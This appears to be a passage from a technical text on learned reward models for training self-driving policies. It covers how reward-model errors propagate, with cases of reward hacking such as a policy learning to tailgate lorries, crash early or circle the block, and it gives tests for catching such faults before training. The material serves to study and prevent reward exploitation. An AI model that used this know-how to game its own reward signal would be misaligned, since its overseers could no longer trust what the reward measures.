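The loss is usually much smaller, because it reaches 10 only if the reward model underrates every step of the best drive and overrates every step of the chosen one. Errors that vary independently from step to step mostly cancel. If each is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, their discounted sum is typically about 0.35 instead of 5. An error common to all driving also cancels, as long as no drive ends early. If every score is between 0.03 and 0.05 too high, ε is 0.05, but the loss cannot exceed 2. But a dirty lens or a wet road affects hundreds of consecutive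 images in the same way, so the errors may not cancel at all.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows ε, the largest error over every scene and action that the policy could produce. A test set gives only the average error over the scenes collected for it. *DriveReward*'s collision score was wrong for about a fifth of its test paths, and one wrong collision score can change the total by as much as 1. With ε = 1, the formula limits the loss to 200, which is twice the largest possible loss and so rules nothing out.

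The formula is more useful for showing how the damage depends on the discount factor, γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the worst case by ten. In small simulated problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that imperfect rewards did less harm when they trained short-sighted policies. But a driving policy that has to slow down for a red light eight seconds away can't be very short-sighted.

### Why the slope of the error matters more than its size

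Consider a single choice of speed, v, on a road where the best speed is 10 metres per second. Leaving later consequences aside, let the true reward be

r(v) = 1 − ((v − 10)/10)²

This is 1 at 10 m/s, 0.96 at 8 or 12 m/s and 0.64 at 4 or 16 m/s.

If the reward model adds 0.2 at every speed, the reward curve moves up but its peak stays at 10 m/s, so the policy still drives as it should.

Suppose instead that the error is 0.04(v − 10), perhaps because faster cars in the training footage tended to be on emptier roads. This error is zero at 10 m/s and only 0.08 at 12 m/s, less than half the size of the harmless constant. But the true reward has a slope of −0.02(v − 10) and the error has a slope of 0.04, so the learned reward peaks at 12 m/s. The policy therefore speeds up from 10 to 12 m/s, which raises the learned reward from 1 to 1.04 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.96.

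The size of the shift also depends on how sharply the true reward peaks. If the true reward fell off more gently, as 1 − ((v − 10)/20)², the same error would move the policy to 18 m/s and reduce the true reward to 0.84. A slight slope in the error hardly affects whether the policy steers into a wall, because a crash lowers the true reward so much, but it can change the following distance a lot, because many distances are nearly as good as the best one.

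An even smaller error can do damage if it changes quickly with speed. Suppose e is 0.02 sin(2π(v − 10)). Its slope reaches 0.126, steeper than the true reward's slope at any speed within about 6 m/s of the best speed. The learned reward then has a separate peak about every 1 m/s between 4.4 and 16 m/s.

The learned reward is highest at 10.2 m/s, so a learner that compared all speeds would lose almost no true reward. But an actor that starts at 18 m/s and follows the slope of the learned reward slows to 16 m/s, where the true reward is 0.64. It stays there because the learned reward falls on both sides.

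This happens only if the critic reproduces the ripple. A network may smooth it out, and so may a policy that varies its actions, as SAC's does. If the speed varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, averaging reduces the ripple to less than 1 per cent of its height but does not reduce the error that rises steadily with speed. Policies that explore are therefore less sensitive to fine ripples in the reward model than to a broad bias towards, say, driving fast.

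The critic can also get the slope wrong on its own. *How to Learn a Useful Critic* (2020) points out that ordinary training fits the critic's estimates but not their slope, which is all that a DDPG actor uses. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) raises the same objection and illustrates it with a toy problem that has one state, one continuous action and a reward that jumps between levels.

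Driving rewards can also change abruptly. The drivable-area score is 1 until the car crosses the edge of the road and 0 afterwards, so its slope is zero on both sides. Any slope in the critic's output near the kerb comes from how the network joins these two values. Even with a perfect reward model, the network can place the transition slightly wrong, which makes the actor steer too close to the kerb or too far from it.

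### Errors that leave the driving unchanged

A change to the reward is harmless if it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues treat rewards as vectors, remove the components that cannot affect how policies compare, and measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number passes this test, but it can still affect training when the objective contains other terms. If a reward model's scores are ten times too large, SAC's bonus for varied actions and a penalty for straying from the reference policy each have only a tenth of their intended weight relative to the reward.

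A less obvious harmless change is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose that Φ is 0.3 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Entering the middle lane then adds 0.297 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.003, and leaving subtracts 0.3. If a car enters and stays for ever, the discounted deductions add up to exactly the 0.297 it gained. If it leaves sooner, the deduction for leaving cancels the rest of the gain, so no pattern of lane changes increases the total discounted reward.

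A learned reward has this form only by chance. If the reward model overrates entering the middle lane but is right about everything else, nothing cancels the bonus, so the policy can collect it repeatedly by weaving in and out of the lane.

Training a reward model on preference labels can lead to a similar error, because comparisons within a scene don't determine how high its scores are overall. If the model scores every motorway scene 0.3 too high, an actor-critic learner gives the policy a bonus for being on the motorway.

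### When a constant error favours crashing

Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless if all drives last equally long, but it may not be if some end early. Kendall and colleagues followed the standard practice of marking the last step of each episode with a flag and having the critic count no reward after it.

Suppose the true reward is 0 for an ordinary step and −5 for a crash, which ends the episode. Driving for ever without crashing has a true return of 0 and is clearly best. Now let the reward model score each ordinary step 0.1 too low. With γ = 0.99, the learned return from endless driving is

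−0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10

Crashing at once gives a learned return of −5, while driving for three seconds and then crashing gives −6.3. The policy that maximises the learned return therefore crashes as soon as it can, even though the crash penalty is fifty times the error in a single step.

If the program kept subtracting 0.1 per step after the crash, the total for crashing would be about −15 and the ranking would be correct again. Lowering γ to 0.9 also keeps the crash as the worst choice, because the total for endless driving is then only −1. A constant positive error can make the car avoid its destination. If arriving earns 5 and ends the episode, a bias of +0.1 per step with γ = 0.99 makes circling the block forever worth 10.

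Rewards that are never negative, such as PDMS or the forward speed that Kendall and colleagues used, don't make crashing attractive in this way. But engineers sometimes subtract the average score so that rewards centre on zero. A policy that drives slightly worse than average then gets a negative reward at every step, so it can limit its losses by ending the drive early.

### Overestimated actions and outdated rewards

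So far the learner has simply maximised the reward it receives. Real learners also change the error along the way.

Choosing the highest-scoring plan favours plans that the reward model overrates. Suppose ten plans are all truly worth 0.80 and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.88. With a hundred plans, it will average about 0.93. If the plans are equally good, picking the top one does no harm, though its score is misleading. If some are dangerous, a larger set is more likely to include a dangerous plan that is also badly overrated.

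The overestimate then feeds back into the critic's training target, which includes the critic's own estimate for the actor's next action. Training has moved the actor towards actions that the critic rates too highly. If this inflates the estimate by 0.01 at each step, the accumulated error approaches 1 with γ = 0.99. SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which helps with mistakes that the critics make independently. This can't remove Qₑ, because both critics learn it from the same reward model.

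A store of past experience creates a different problem if engineers correct the reward model during training. Kendall and colleagues' program saved the state, action, reward, next state and end-of-episode flag for each step. Their reward was a measured speed, so old records stayed correct. With a learned reward, old records keep the scores that the earlier version of the model gave. If the old version scored a close pass at 0.8, the new one scores it at 0.2, and the store holds equal numbers of both scores, a critic trained with squared error learns their average, 0.5, as the immediate reward.

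Kendall and colleagues' program also replayed a record more often the more it differed from the critic's estimate, which speeds up learning when the difference is informative. Once the critic had mostly learned the new rewards, records with outdated rewards would differ from its estimates, so the program would tend to replay them more often. Kendall and colleagues had no reason to test for this effect. Recomputing the rewards before each use would avoid it.

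### Magnifying small differences between plans

For each plan in a scene's group, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the plan's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the plan's *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that plan.

Four safe plans might score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. Their standard deviation is 0.007, so the lowest-scoring plan gets an advantage of −1.4. In a second scene, three plans score 0.8 and the fourth scores 0 because it hits a pedestrian. The standard deviation is now 0.35, and the colliding plan gets −1.7. The update therefore discourages scoring 0.01 below the mean nearly as strongly as it discourages a collision. If the reward model is accurate only to within 0.01, the order of the four safe plans may be entirely wrong, but the update is just as large.

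Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found in *Plan-R1* that this weighting could make a planner less safe. Their planner received a map and the positions of other road users, and built its path from a set of 1,024 short movements. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, then applied GRPO with a hand-written reward that dropped to zero if the vehicle collided or left the road. After the imitation stage, nearly 80 per cent of the groups contained no safety violation, so most updates came from differences in comfort, speed and progress.

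The planner's collision score, where higher is better, fell from 94.83 before reinforcement learning to 93.87 after ordinary GRPO. When Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead of each group's standard deviation, the score reached 97.32, but progress fell from 94.11 under ordinary GRPO to 91.94. Because rules computed the reward, small differences in reward were real differences in comfort or progress. With a learned reward, some small differences would be errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation would enlarge them as much as the real ones.

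Standardising rewards within each group of sampled paths can also help. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, call it vital for their system, which drives from camera images and keeps written notes about what it has passed. Their driving reward falls by 0.2 for each metre of average distance from the human driver's path, down to a minimum of −1. The sampled paths differ by ten centimetres in some scenes and ten metres in others, so without standardisation the scenes with large differences would dominate training.

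The two results are compatible. Yan and colleagues directly measure the quantity they want to reduce, so enlarging a ten-centimetre difference gives the policy useful information. Whether to enlarge differences in a learned reward depends on how its typical error within a group compares with the real differences between the plans. Jiang and colleagues standardise the advantages of groups of plans scored by their camera-based reward model, but nobody can make that comparison without a figure for the model's accuracy on held-out scenes.

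With standardisation, the policy gradient also no longer splits into a true part and an error part, because the divisor depends on r and e together. An error in one plan's score therefore changes the advantages of all the others.

### Scoring imagined scenes

Real driving is slow and dangerous, and a detailed simulator is expensive, so some policies are trained in a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts what happens after each action. The reward model then has to score predicted scenes, including some that could never occur.

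Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studied this with a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, and each shot costs 1 point. A hit makes the target explode and earns 10 points, or 20 in the bullseye. In one version, the dynamics model predicts each pixel from a patch of neighbouring pixels. The patch is too small to show what hit the target, so the explosions it predicts are malformed.

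A programmer who knows the rules would probably write a reward function that checks for explosions of the right shape. This function is correct on every screen the real game can produce, but on the imagined screens it finds no explosion and gives no reward for a hit, so the planner has no reason to shoot. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with this "perfect" reward failed, and a reward model trained only on real screens did poorly. A third reward model was trained on imagined screens paired with the rewards the real game gave for the same actions. With it, the planner did about as well as with a perfect dynamics model.

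Talvitie also proved a bound that explains the result. Run the real game and the dynamics model side by side with the same actions. Then:

average error in estimated return ≤ discounted sum of the average gaps between real reward and imagined reward

The imagined screens can be wrong in any way without affecting the bound, provided that each one receives the reward of the real screen it stands for. The proof assumes a game without randomness and actions chosen without looking at the screen. A driving policy reacts to what its cameras show, so the bound doesn't carry over directly.

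Errors in a dynamics model can lead a policy to drive dangerously even when the reward model is accurate. If the dynamics model blurs a distant pedestrian into a lamp post, a reward model that makes no errors on real footage will correctly detect no pedestrian in the image. The policy can then receive a high reward for driving through the place where the pedestrian would have been.

Tang and colleagues used a frozen copy of their imitation-trained network to predict how other road users would move, and tested it by feeding it increasingly wrong positions for the car itself. Its average prediction error was 1.03 metres with correct positions, 1.14 metres with typical position errors of 0.3 metres and 1.26 metres with typical errors of 10 metres. They took this as evidence of robustness. It may be for small errors, but a network that ignored the car completely would pass the same test and be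 useless for learning how a cyclist reacts to being overtaken. Training with the network did give a better overall driving score in simulation than replaying recorded traffic, 90.0 against 87.4, which suggests that its predictions were somewhat useful.

### Moving into scenes where the reward model is wrong

Training changes which scenes the policy encounters, even with a perfect dynamics model. Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99 per cent of the scenes in its training footage. In the other 1 per cent, the car is close behind a white lorry, which the model mistakes for open road, and the score is 0.5 too high. The average error across the footage is 0.005, which looks very good.

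A policy that spends 1 per cent of its time behind white lorries gains 0.5 in return from the error over a drive with γ = 0.99. Tailgating them scores well, so training makes it more common. Once the policy spends 60 per cent of its time there, the error contributes 30 to a return that should never exceed 100. The reward model's weights haven't changed, and its average error on the original footage is still 0.005. The error contributes more because the occupancy measure, which weights each situation by how much time the policy spends in it, has changed.

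Jiang and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this kind of drift because they kept the reward model fixed while PPO changed the planner. The half-finished paths in the reward model's training data cover mistakes the planner made before PPO began, but PPO can move the planner towards paths unlike any of these.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on an imperfect learned reward often starts well. In their account, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the learned reward and the true reward each define a direction in the same space. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the learned reward also gains true reward at first.

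The policy eventually reaches a boundary of the set of achievable behaviours and can't go further in that direction. It then moves along the boundary in whatever direction still raises the learned reward, which may lower the true reward. For a car, the early gains might come from staying on the road and avoiding collisions, which both rewards favour. After that, the easiest way to gain more learned reward may be to pull in behind a white lorry.

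The true reward doesn't always fall. Karwowski and colleagues simulated grid worlds and other small problems, with true and learned rewards drawn at random and mixed in varying proportions, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The fall was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small. The 19.3 per cent figure isn't an estimate for driving, where the errors come from cameras and labels and the policy has far more ways to exploit them.

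## Testing the reward model before training a policy on it

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it, but this is slow and the result is hard to interpret. If the car drives badly, the reward may be wrong, or the learning algorithm may have failed to maximise it. If the car drives well, the reward may still be wrong about situations that never came up. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C. A policy trained on a reward model that ranks them A, C, B behaves perfectly while A is available, but chooses C, the worst outcome, when A is not.

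Testing the reward model can catch many faults before engineers train a policy on it. The easiest tests take minutes and use labels that engineers already have, while the most demanding need people or a simulator to judge new plans.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Engineers usually start by holding back some labelled clips from training and checking how often the model gets them right. All clips from one drive should go in the same set, either training or held-out, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network that has memorised one will probably be right about the other.

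Suppose the held-out set contains 900 safe candidate plans and 100 unsafe ones, and the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, which is close to *DriveReward*'s accuracy on collisions. It passes 720 safe plans and 20 unsafe ones. The chance that a plan picked at random is unsafe falls from 10 per cent before filtering to 2.7 per cent after, so the model looks like a useful filter.

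But a policy in training doesn't pick plans at random. If the 20 unsafe plans also make faster progress, they earn more reward than most of the safe ones, and the policy learns to produce plans like them, even though the model's accuracy on the held-out set is still 80 per cent. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises the general objection that a test set measures accuracy on one distribution of data, and optimising the reward necessarily changes that distribution.

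Overall accuracy would even rank this model below one that passes all 1,000 plans, which is right 90 per cent of the time. The same labels give two more useful measures, the share of unsafe plans that the model catches and how often it puts two plans for the same scene in the right order. The second matters because the policy learns from differences between plans.

Many test clips are needed to measure how often the reward model misses rare violations. If the held-out set contains 30 red-light violations and the model catches them all, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 violations without a miss.

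Testing a reward model against the labels detects only estimation errors, so a model with a perfect score can still have specification errors. If the labels wrongly penalise emergency stops, a model that also penalises them counts as correct. Finding specification errors requires tests that don't depend on the labels.

### Eight checks on a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight "sanity checks" and applies them to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which it examines closely. In the table, a *fault* means the reward itself is wrong, and a *warning* means it needs a closer look.

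| Check | What failure looks like | Meaning | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of measuring outcomes | Fault | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | The drive that people agree is worse has the higher return | Fault | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference point | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | Fault | 9 of 9 failed |
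| Learnable loophole | Trained policies repeat bad behaviour that earns reward | Fault | No blatant cases |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores something people care about | Warning | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | Warning | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove acceptably | Warning | 8 of 8 that described their process |
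| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward formula, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a drive | Warning | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping is safe when it is potential-based, but eight of the closely examined publications used shaping and none showed that theirs was safe. The lane-keeping rule in EPDMS, which penalizes a driver for going around a stopped van, also fails this check, as would a reward model that had learned the rule perfectly.

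Designing a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because it fits the reward to one learner and one length of training. Designers then typically train the final policy for longer than any of the trial runs, so they haven't seen what behavior the reward produces after that much training. Engineers may be tempted to tune a learned reward by trial and error too, since they can adjust the weights on its sub-scores.

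### Parked or crashed?

People find it hard to score drives consistently but can often say which of two is better. The check of preference order uses such easy cases. If G is the return of a whole drive, a correct reward satisfies

A is worse than B ⟺ G(A) < G(B)

The audit compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. The two returns could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards examined closely, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. Under these seven, the reward accumulated while driving, or the penalty for standing still, outweighs the collision penalty.

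*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an obstacle that blocks the lane. If the reward function subtracts a little for every moment without progress, a long enough wait lowers the total reward more than driving into the obstacle does.

A reward that fails on even one pair of drives has a flaw. Passing is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because a reward that passes might still score a crash only slightly lower than parking.

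### How much risk is acceptable?

The check of indifference points measures by how much. Suppose a car that sets off reaches its destination with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

For any higher chance of success, the reward favours driving.

Take a 10 km trip on which staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 100 and crashing earns −900. Then 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* converts this into a distance:

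km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95

If the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for arriving, nine successful trips offset one crash. With 10 km trips and 5 km driven before the crash, the indifference point between driving and parking is one crash every 95 km, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 100 km. Moving the indifference point to one crash every 500,000 km would require a penalty of about 5 million.

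The audit compared the nine rewards with rough estimates of American drivers' crash rates. Drunk driving is illegal but 16-year-olds may drive, so the crash rates of these groups give some idea of the risk that society accepts. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour using a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16–17-year-old. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and one of the rewards was for a racing video game, but the gap is so large that these caveats hardly matter.

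One objection is that a very large collision penalty may teach a policy that still drives poorly never to move. The paper proposes starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The objection is somewhat weaker now that most driving policies are first trained by imitation.

A reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 has no room for a large penalty. PDMS gives a perfect plan 1 and a collision 0. A car that stands still when it could move loses only its progress points, so it gets 7/12, or 0.58. Suppose an actor-critic learner adds up these scores without discounting over three drives of equal duration. The parked car averages 0.58 per step, the successful one 1, and the one that crashes halfway 0.5. This ranking is correct, but the parked car beats the crashing one by only 0.08. A policy that completes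 one trip in six and crashes halfway through the other five scores the same as staying parked, and on 10 km trips that is one collision every 7 km.

PDMS is a score for comparing driving plans about four seconds long, where a score of 0 is a severe penalty. But over a whole drive, a car that crashes loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards.

### Running the checks on camera footage

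With a hand-written reward, engineers can calculate a drive's return on paper. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests that its checks can also partly evaluate learned rewards, but if the reward is a neural network, engineers must first run it on the drives to calculate their returns.

Engineers can easily get footage of a parked car and of successful trips. If the model scores planned paths, they can create a crash example by taking a real image of a parked van and entering a path that runs into it. If the model scores only images, they need a simulator, or a test track and a foam car. They then run each drive through the reward model and add up its outputs, ending the drive by the same rule the training program uses.

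The audit left out discounting, which is reasonable for judging whole trips. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash five minutes into a drive has almost no effect on the discounted return from the start of the drive. Engineers should therefore also test the reward model on clips that begin a few seconds before a crash, using the discount factor from training.

Simulated clips also need a control. A reward model fitted to real footage may give rendered scenes low scores merely because they look odd. If safe simulated drives score 0.2 lower than similar real ones, a low score for a simulated crash is weak evidence that the model recognizes crashes.

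Scores vary from scene to scene, so each comparison needs dozens of scenes. Besides parking and crashing, engineers could compare waiting behind an obstacle with hitting it, or driving to the destination with circling the block. Another useful pair, from the paper's discussion of progress, is a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward proportional to progress gives both the same average, but most passengers would rather have a cancellation than be left halfway.

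### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Hand-picked drives test the reward model only in situations that someone thought to include. A *reward distance* measures how much two reward functions differ across a large sample of driving. Ideally, engineers would compare the reward model with the true reward. Nobody has the true reward, so they have to use a substitute, such as a simulator's rules, and the distance then can't reveal errors in those rules.

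Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work well, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the scores without changing which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues remove both effects with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). For a reward R that depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′, they first compute

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

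The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random from chosen distributions, in practice usually those of the data. If shaping adds a bonus for being in a certain state, the bonus changes the first term and the averages by opposite amounts and so disappears. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

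The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Let the loss be the true return that the car gives up by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Then:

loss ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the sample underrepresents what either of these two policies does. If one policy spends 60 per cent of its time behind white lorries, but only 1 per cent of the sample shows that situation, K is at least 60. If the sample contains no white lorries, K is not finite and there is no guarantee.

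Even with K and ‖R‖ both equal to 1, the bound is 1,600 times the distance when γ is 0.99. If returns range from 0 to 100, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.06. Gleave and colleagues' version for continuous states also assumes that rewards don't jump, but a drivable-area score jumps at the kerb. For driving, EPIC is therefore more useful for comparing reward models than for certifying one.

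Gleave and colleagues built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own method, and it shows how much the sample matters. In the task, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is correct everywhere except near one spot, which scores higher than the goal and lies beyond the wall, well away from the best route to the goal. On transitions from random movement, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. The distance was 0.036 for a network fitted to correct reward labels, although a policy trained on that network did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

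On transitions from an expert, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, almost a perfect match. But policies trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. Only data that mixed expert and random movement included enough visits to the spot where Mirage is wrong to reveal the error, with a distance of 0.397. Recordings of good human drivers resemble the expert's data, so engineers who rely on them alone could easily miss such a spot.

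### Jumps that a car can't make

EPIC's averages pair states at random, so a camera-based reward model would have to score impossible transitions, such as a car moving from a motorway to a car park in a tenth of a second. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are unreliable on such transitions and can make EPIC misleading. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of how the world moves, which keeps the comparisons close to the reward model's training data.

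One experiment tested two measures of the distance between reward functions, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences earned a return of 33, while one trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels earned 82. On transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-based reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, but that gap is small given how much the returns differed.

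DARD is sensitive to noise when all available actions lead to nearly the same reward, as happens when time steps are short and the reward is smooth. This is often the case for a driving policy that chooses an action ten times a second. Wulfe and colleagues also gave their reward networks lists of numbers instead of images.

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage over a fixed policy's average behaviour, then rescales the results and compares them. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It bounds the worst loss from above and below, so a large distance means that the learned reward ranks some policy above a much better one. EPIC and DARD lack this pair of guarantees. Skalse and colleagues proved the guarantees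 for STARC only for finite sets of states and actions.

They then compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. On a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflated it. Two equivalent rewards were 0.9 apart instead of 0, while two opposite rewards were 1.7 apart. The distances still ranked the rewards sensibly, but it would be hard to choose a maximum acceptable distance.

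*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied EPIC to a reward computed from images by CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. Because the reward depended only on the state after each action, EPIC's averages reduced to subtracting a constant, and the distance depended only on the plain correlation between the two rewards. This simplification avoids impossible transitions and would also work for a driving reward that ignores the action, but not for one that scores a planned path. In the paper's experiments with a simulated humanoid, the states came from an expert policy, which is the kind of sample that made Mirage look perfect.

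### Changing the picture

A distance doesn't show which parts of an image the reward model's score depends on. Suppose that in most of the training footage, cars are already braking at the red lights. The reward model may have learned to respond to the brake lights instead of the traffic lights, and if so, it will fail at a junction with no other cars.

Engineers can test a reward model by editing images. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the lorry ahead or a water drop on the lens, and check that the scores stay roughly the same. Then they change something that should matter, such as turning a green light red or adding a cyclist, and check that scores fall for the plans this makes worse.

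How close two scores must be to count as roughly the same depends on the plans being compared. If the scores of two plans in a scene differ by 0.05, an irrelevant edit that changes one score by 0.1 can reverse their order. An edit that raises every plan's score by 0.1 keeps the order within the scene, but an actor-critic learner would still learn to seek out scenes with the edited feature.

Editing software leaves traces in the image, and the network may react to those traces rather than to the intended change. Repainting a white lorry in the same white is a good control, since any change in score must then come from the editing.

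Two cruder tests need no editing. Engineers can keep the image and substitute a path from another scene. If the scores hardly change, they depend on the scene and not on the driving. Engineers can also keep the path and blank out the image. Any sub-score that the model still gets right doesn't depend on the camera. *DriveReward*'s result on following commands might well stay near-perfect without the image, because the command and the path's coordinates may be enough to tell whether the car turned. That wouldn't be a fault, but the result would be weak evidence of how well the model interprets the road scene.

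### Searching for bad plans with high scores

Testing with image edits requires someone to suspect that the lorry's colour affects the score, but an automated search doesn't. A program starts with an ordinary plan and repeatedly changes the path to raise the reward model's score. People or a simulator then judge the result.

If the network takes coordinates as numbers, the program can use the gradient of the score to find higher-scoring paths, much as some actor-critic methods use the critic's gradient to improve the actor. *DriveReward* receives the path as text, so it is simpler to generate thousands of paths and keep the highest-scoring ones.

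The search must be limited to acceleration and turning that a car is capable of. Otherwise it may return paths that no policy could drive, such as a sudden jump sideways. Searching over individual pixels has a similar weakness. Tiny changes to an image can fool many networks, but a driving policy can change its camera image only by changing where the car goes. It makes more sense to vary the traffic, the weather and the car's position in a simulator.

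Reviewers should see the search results mixed with ordinary plans, without knowing which are which. Suppose they reject 2 of 100 ordinary plans that the model passed and 30 of the 100 highest-scoring plans from the search. The model is then fairly reliable on ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximize its scores will drive badly. Engineers can relabel the rejected plans and train the model on them.

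If reviewers reject nothing, the search may have been too weak. It is also unclear how often there is a fault to find. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage by hand, so it shows that a serious fault can stay hidden, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

### Picking the best of four

The last test before training uses the reward model to choose between plans from an existing policy. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy proposes N plans for each scene and the car follows the one the reward model scores highest. This is a mild form of optimisation, because the reward affects the driving but doesn't change the policy's weights.

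*DriveReward* reports such a test with N = 4. For each scene, a driving policy called AdaThinkDrive produced four plans, the reward model chose one, and NAVSIM's simulator scored it. The comparison is a perfect selector, which always chose the plan with the highest PDMS. Higher is better in every column.

| Selection | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
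| One plan, no selection | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Reward model's choice | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Perfect selector | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

The reward model gained 0.2 points, less than a tenth of the 2.7 points that the perfect selector gained. *DriveReward* calls the gain relatively marginal but still describes the selection as robust.

The sub-scores are more worrying than the total. The reward model's choices achieved most of the available progress, but they were slightly worse than unselected plans on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. The table gives no error margins, so differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points could be chance. But all three safety scores got worse, while the perfect selector improved all three along with progress. The simplest explanation is that the reward model identifies faster plans but often misses dangerous ones.

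Increasing N, the number of plans per scene, makes the test stricter. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's plans contain a fault that the reward model always scores highest. With four plans per scene, the reward model picks a faulty plan in about 4 per cent of scenes. With 64 plans it does so in 47 per cent, and with 256 in 92 per cent. Engineers can run the test at several values of N and plot the simulator's score next to the reward model's. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the simulator's score falls, they have found reward hacking before training a policy on the reward model.

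Selection can only choose from plans the policy already produces, and it scores each plan separately, with no critic adding up later rewards. During training, a policy can learn to produce plans it would never have proposed before.

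## Training a first policy and reading its faults

A policy trained on the reward model can learn to drive in ways that no test plan covered. To tell whether its driving has improved, engineers need a measure other than the reward.

### Three scores for the same drives

A simple method is to save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, let every copy drive the same test routes, and plot three things for those drives:

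- the reward model's score
- the score that the labelling rule or the raters would give
- independent measures that played no part in the labels, such as collisions per kilometre, arrivals and harsh braking

If the reward model's score rises while the rule's score falls, the policy is exploiting the model's estimation error. If both scores rise while collisions become more frequent, the rule is wrong.

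Suppose the reward model scores the policy 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 at four checkpoints, and the rule that produced its training labels gives 0.68, 0.75, 0.79 and 0.82. The reward model is still reproducing its labels fairly well. But if the car has 9, 4, 5 and 11 collisions per 1,000 km at those checkpoints, the rule stopped tracking safety around the second one, because its scores kept rising while collisions increased. Engineers should compare footage from the second and fourth checkpoints to see what changed.

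Rare events make these curves noisy. If one copy of the policy collides 5 times in 100 drives and the next 8 times, chance can easily explain the difference. The number of collisions per drive is also misleading when drives get shorter, so the log should include the distance covered and how each drive ended.

Engineers can use a fourth curve to check the critic, comparing its estimate at the start of a drive with the discounted reward the car then collects. If the estimate keeps climbing but the collected reward doesn't, the fault is in the critic, not the reward model.

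### A merging car that stops

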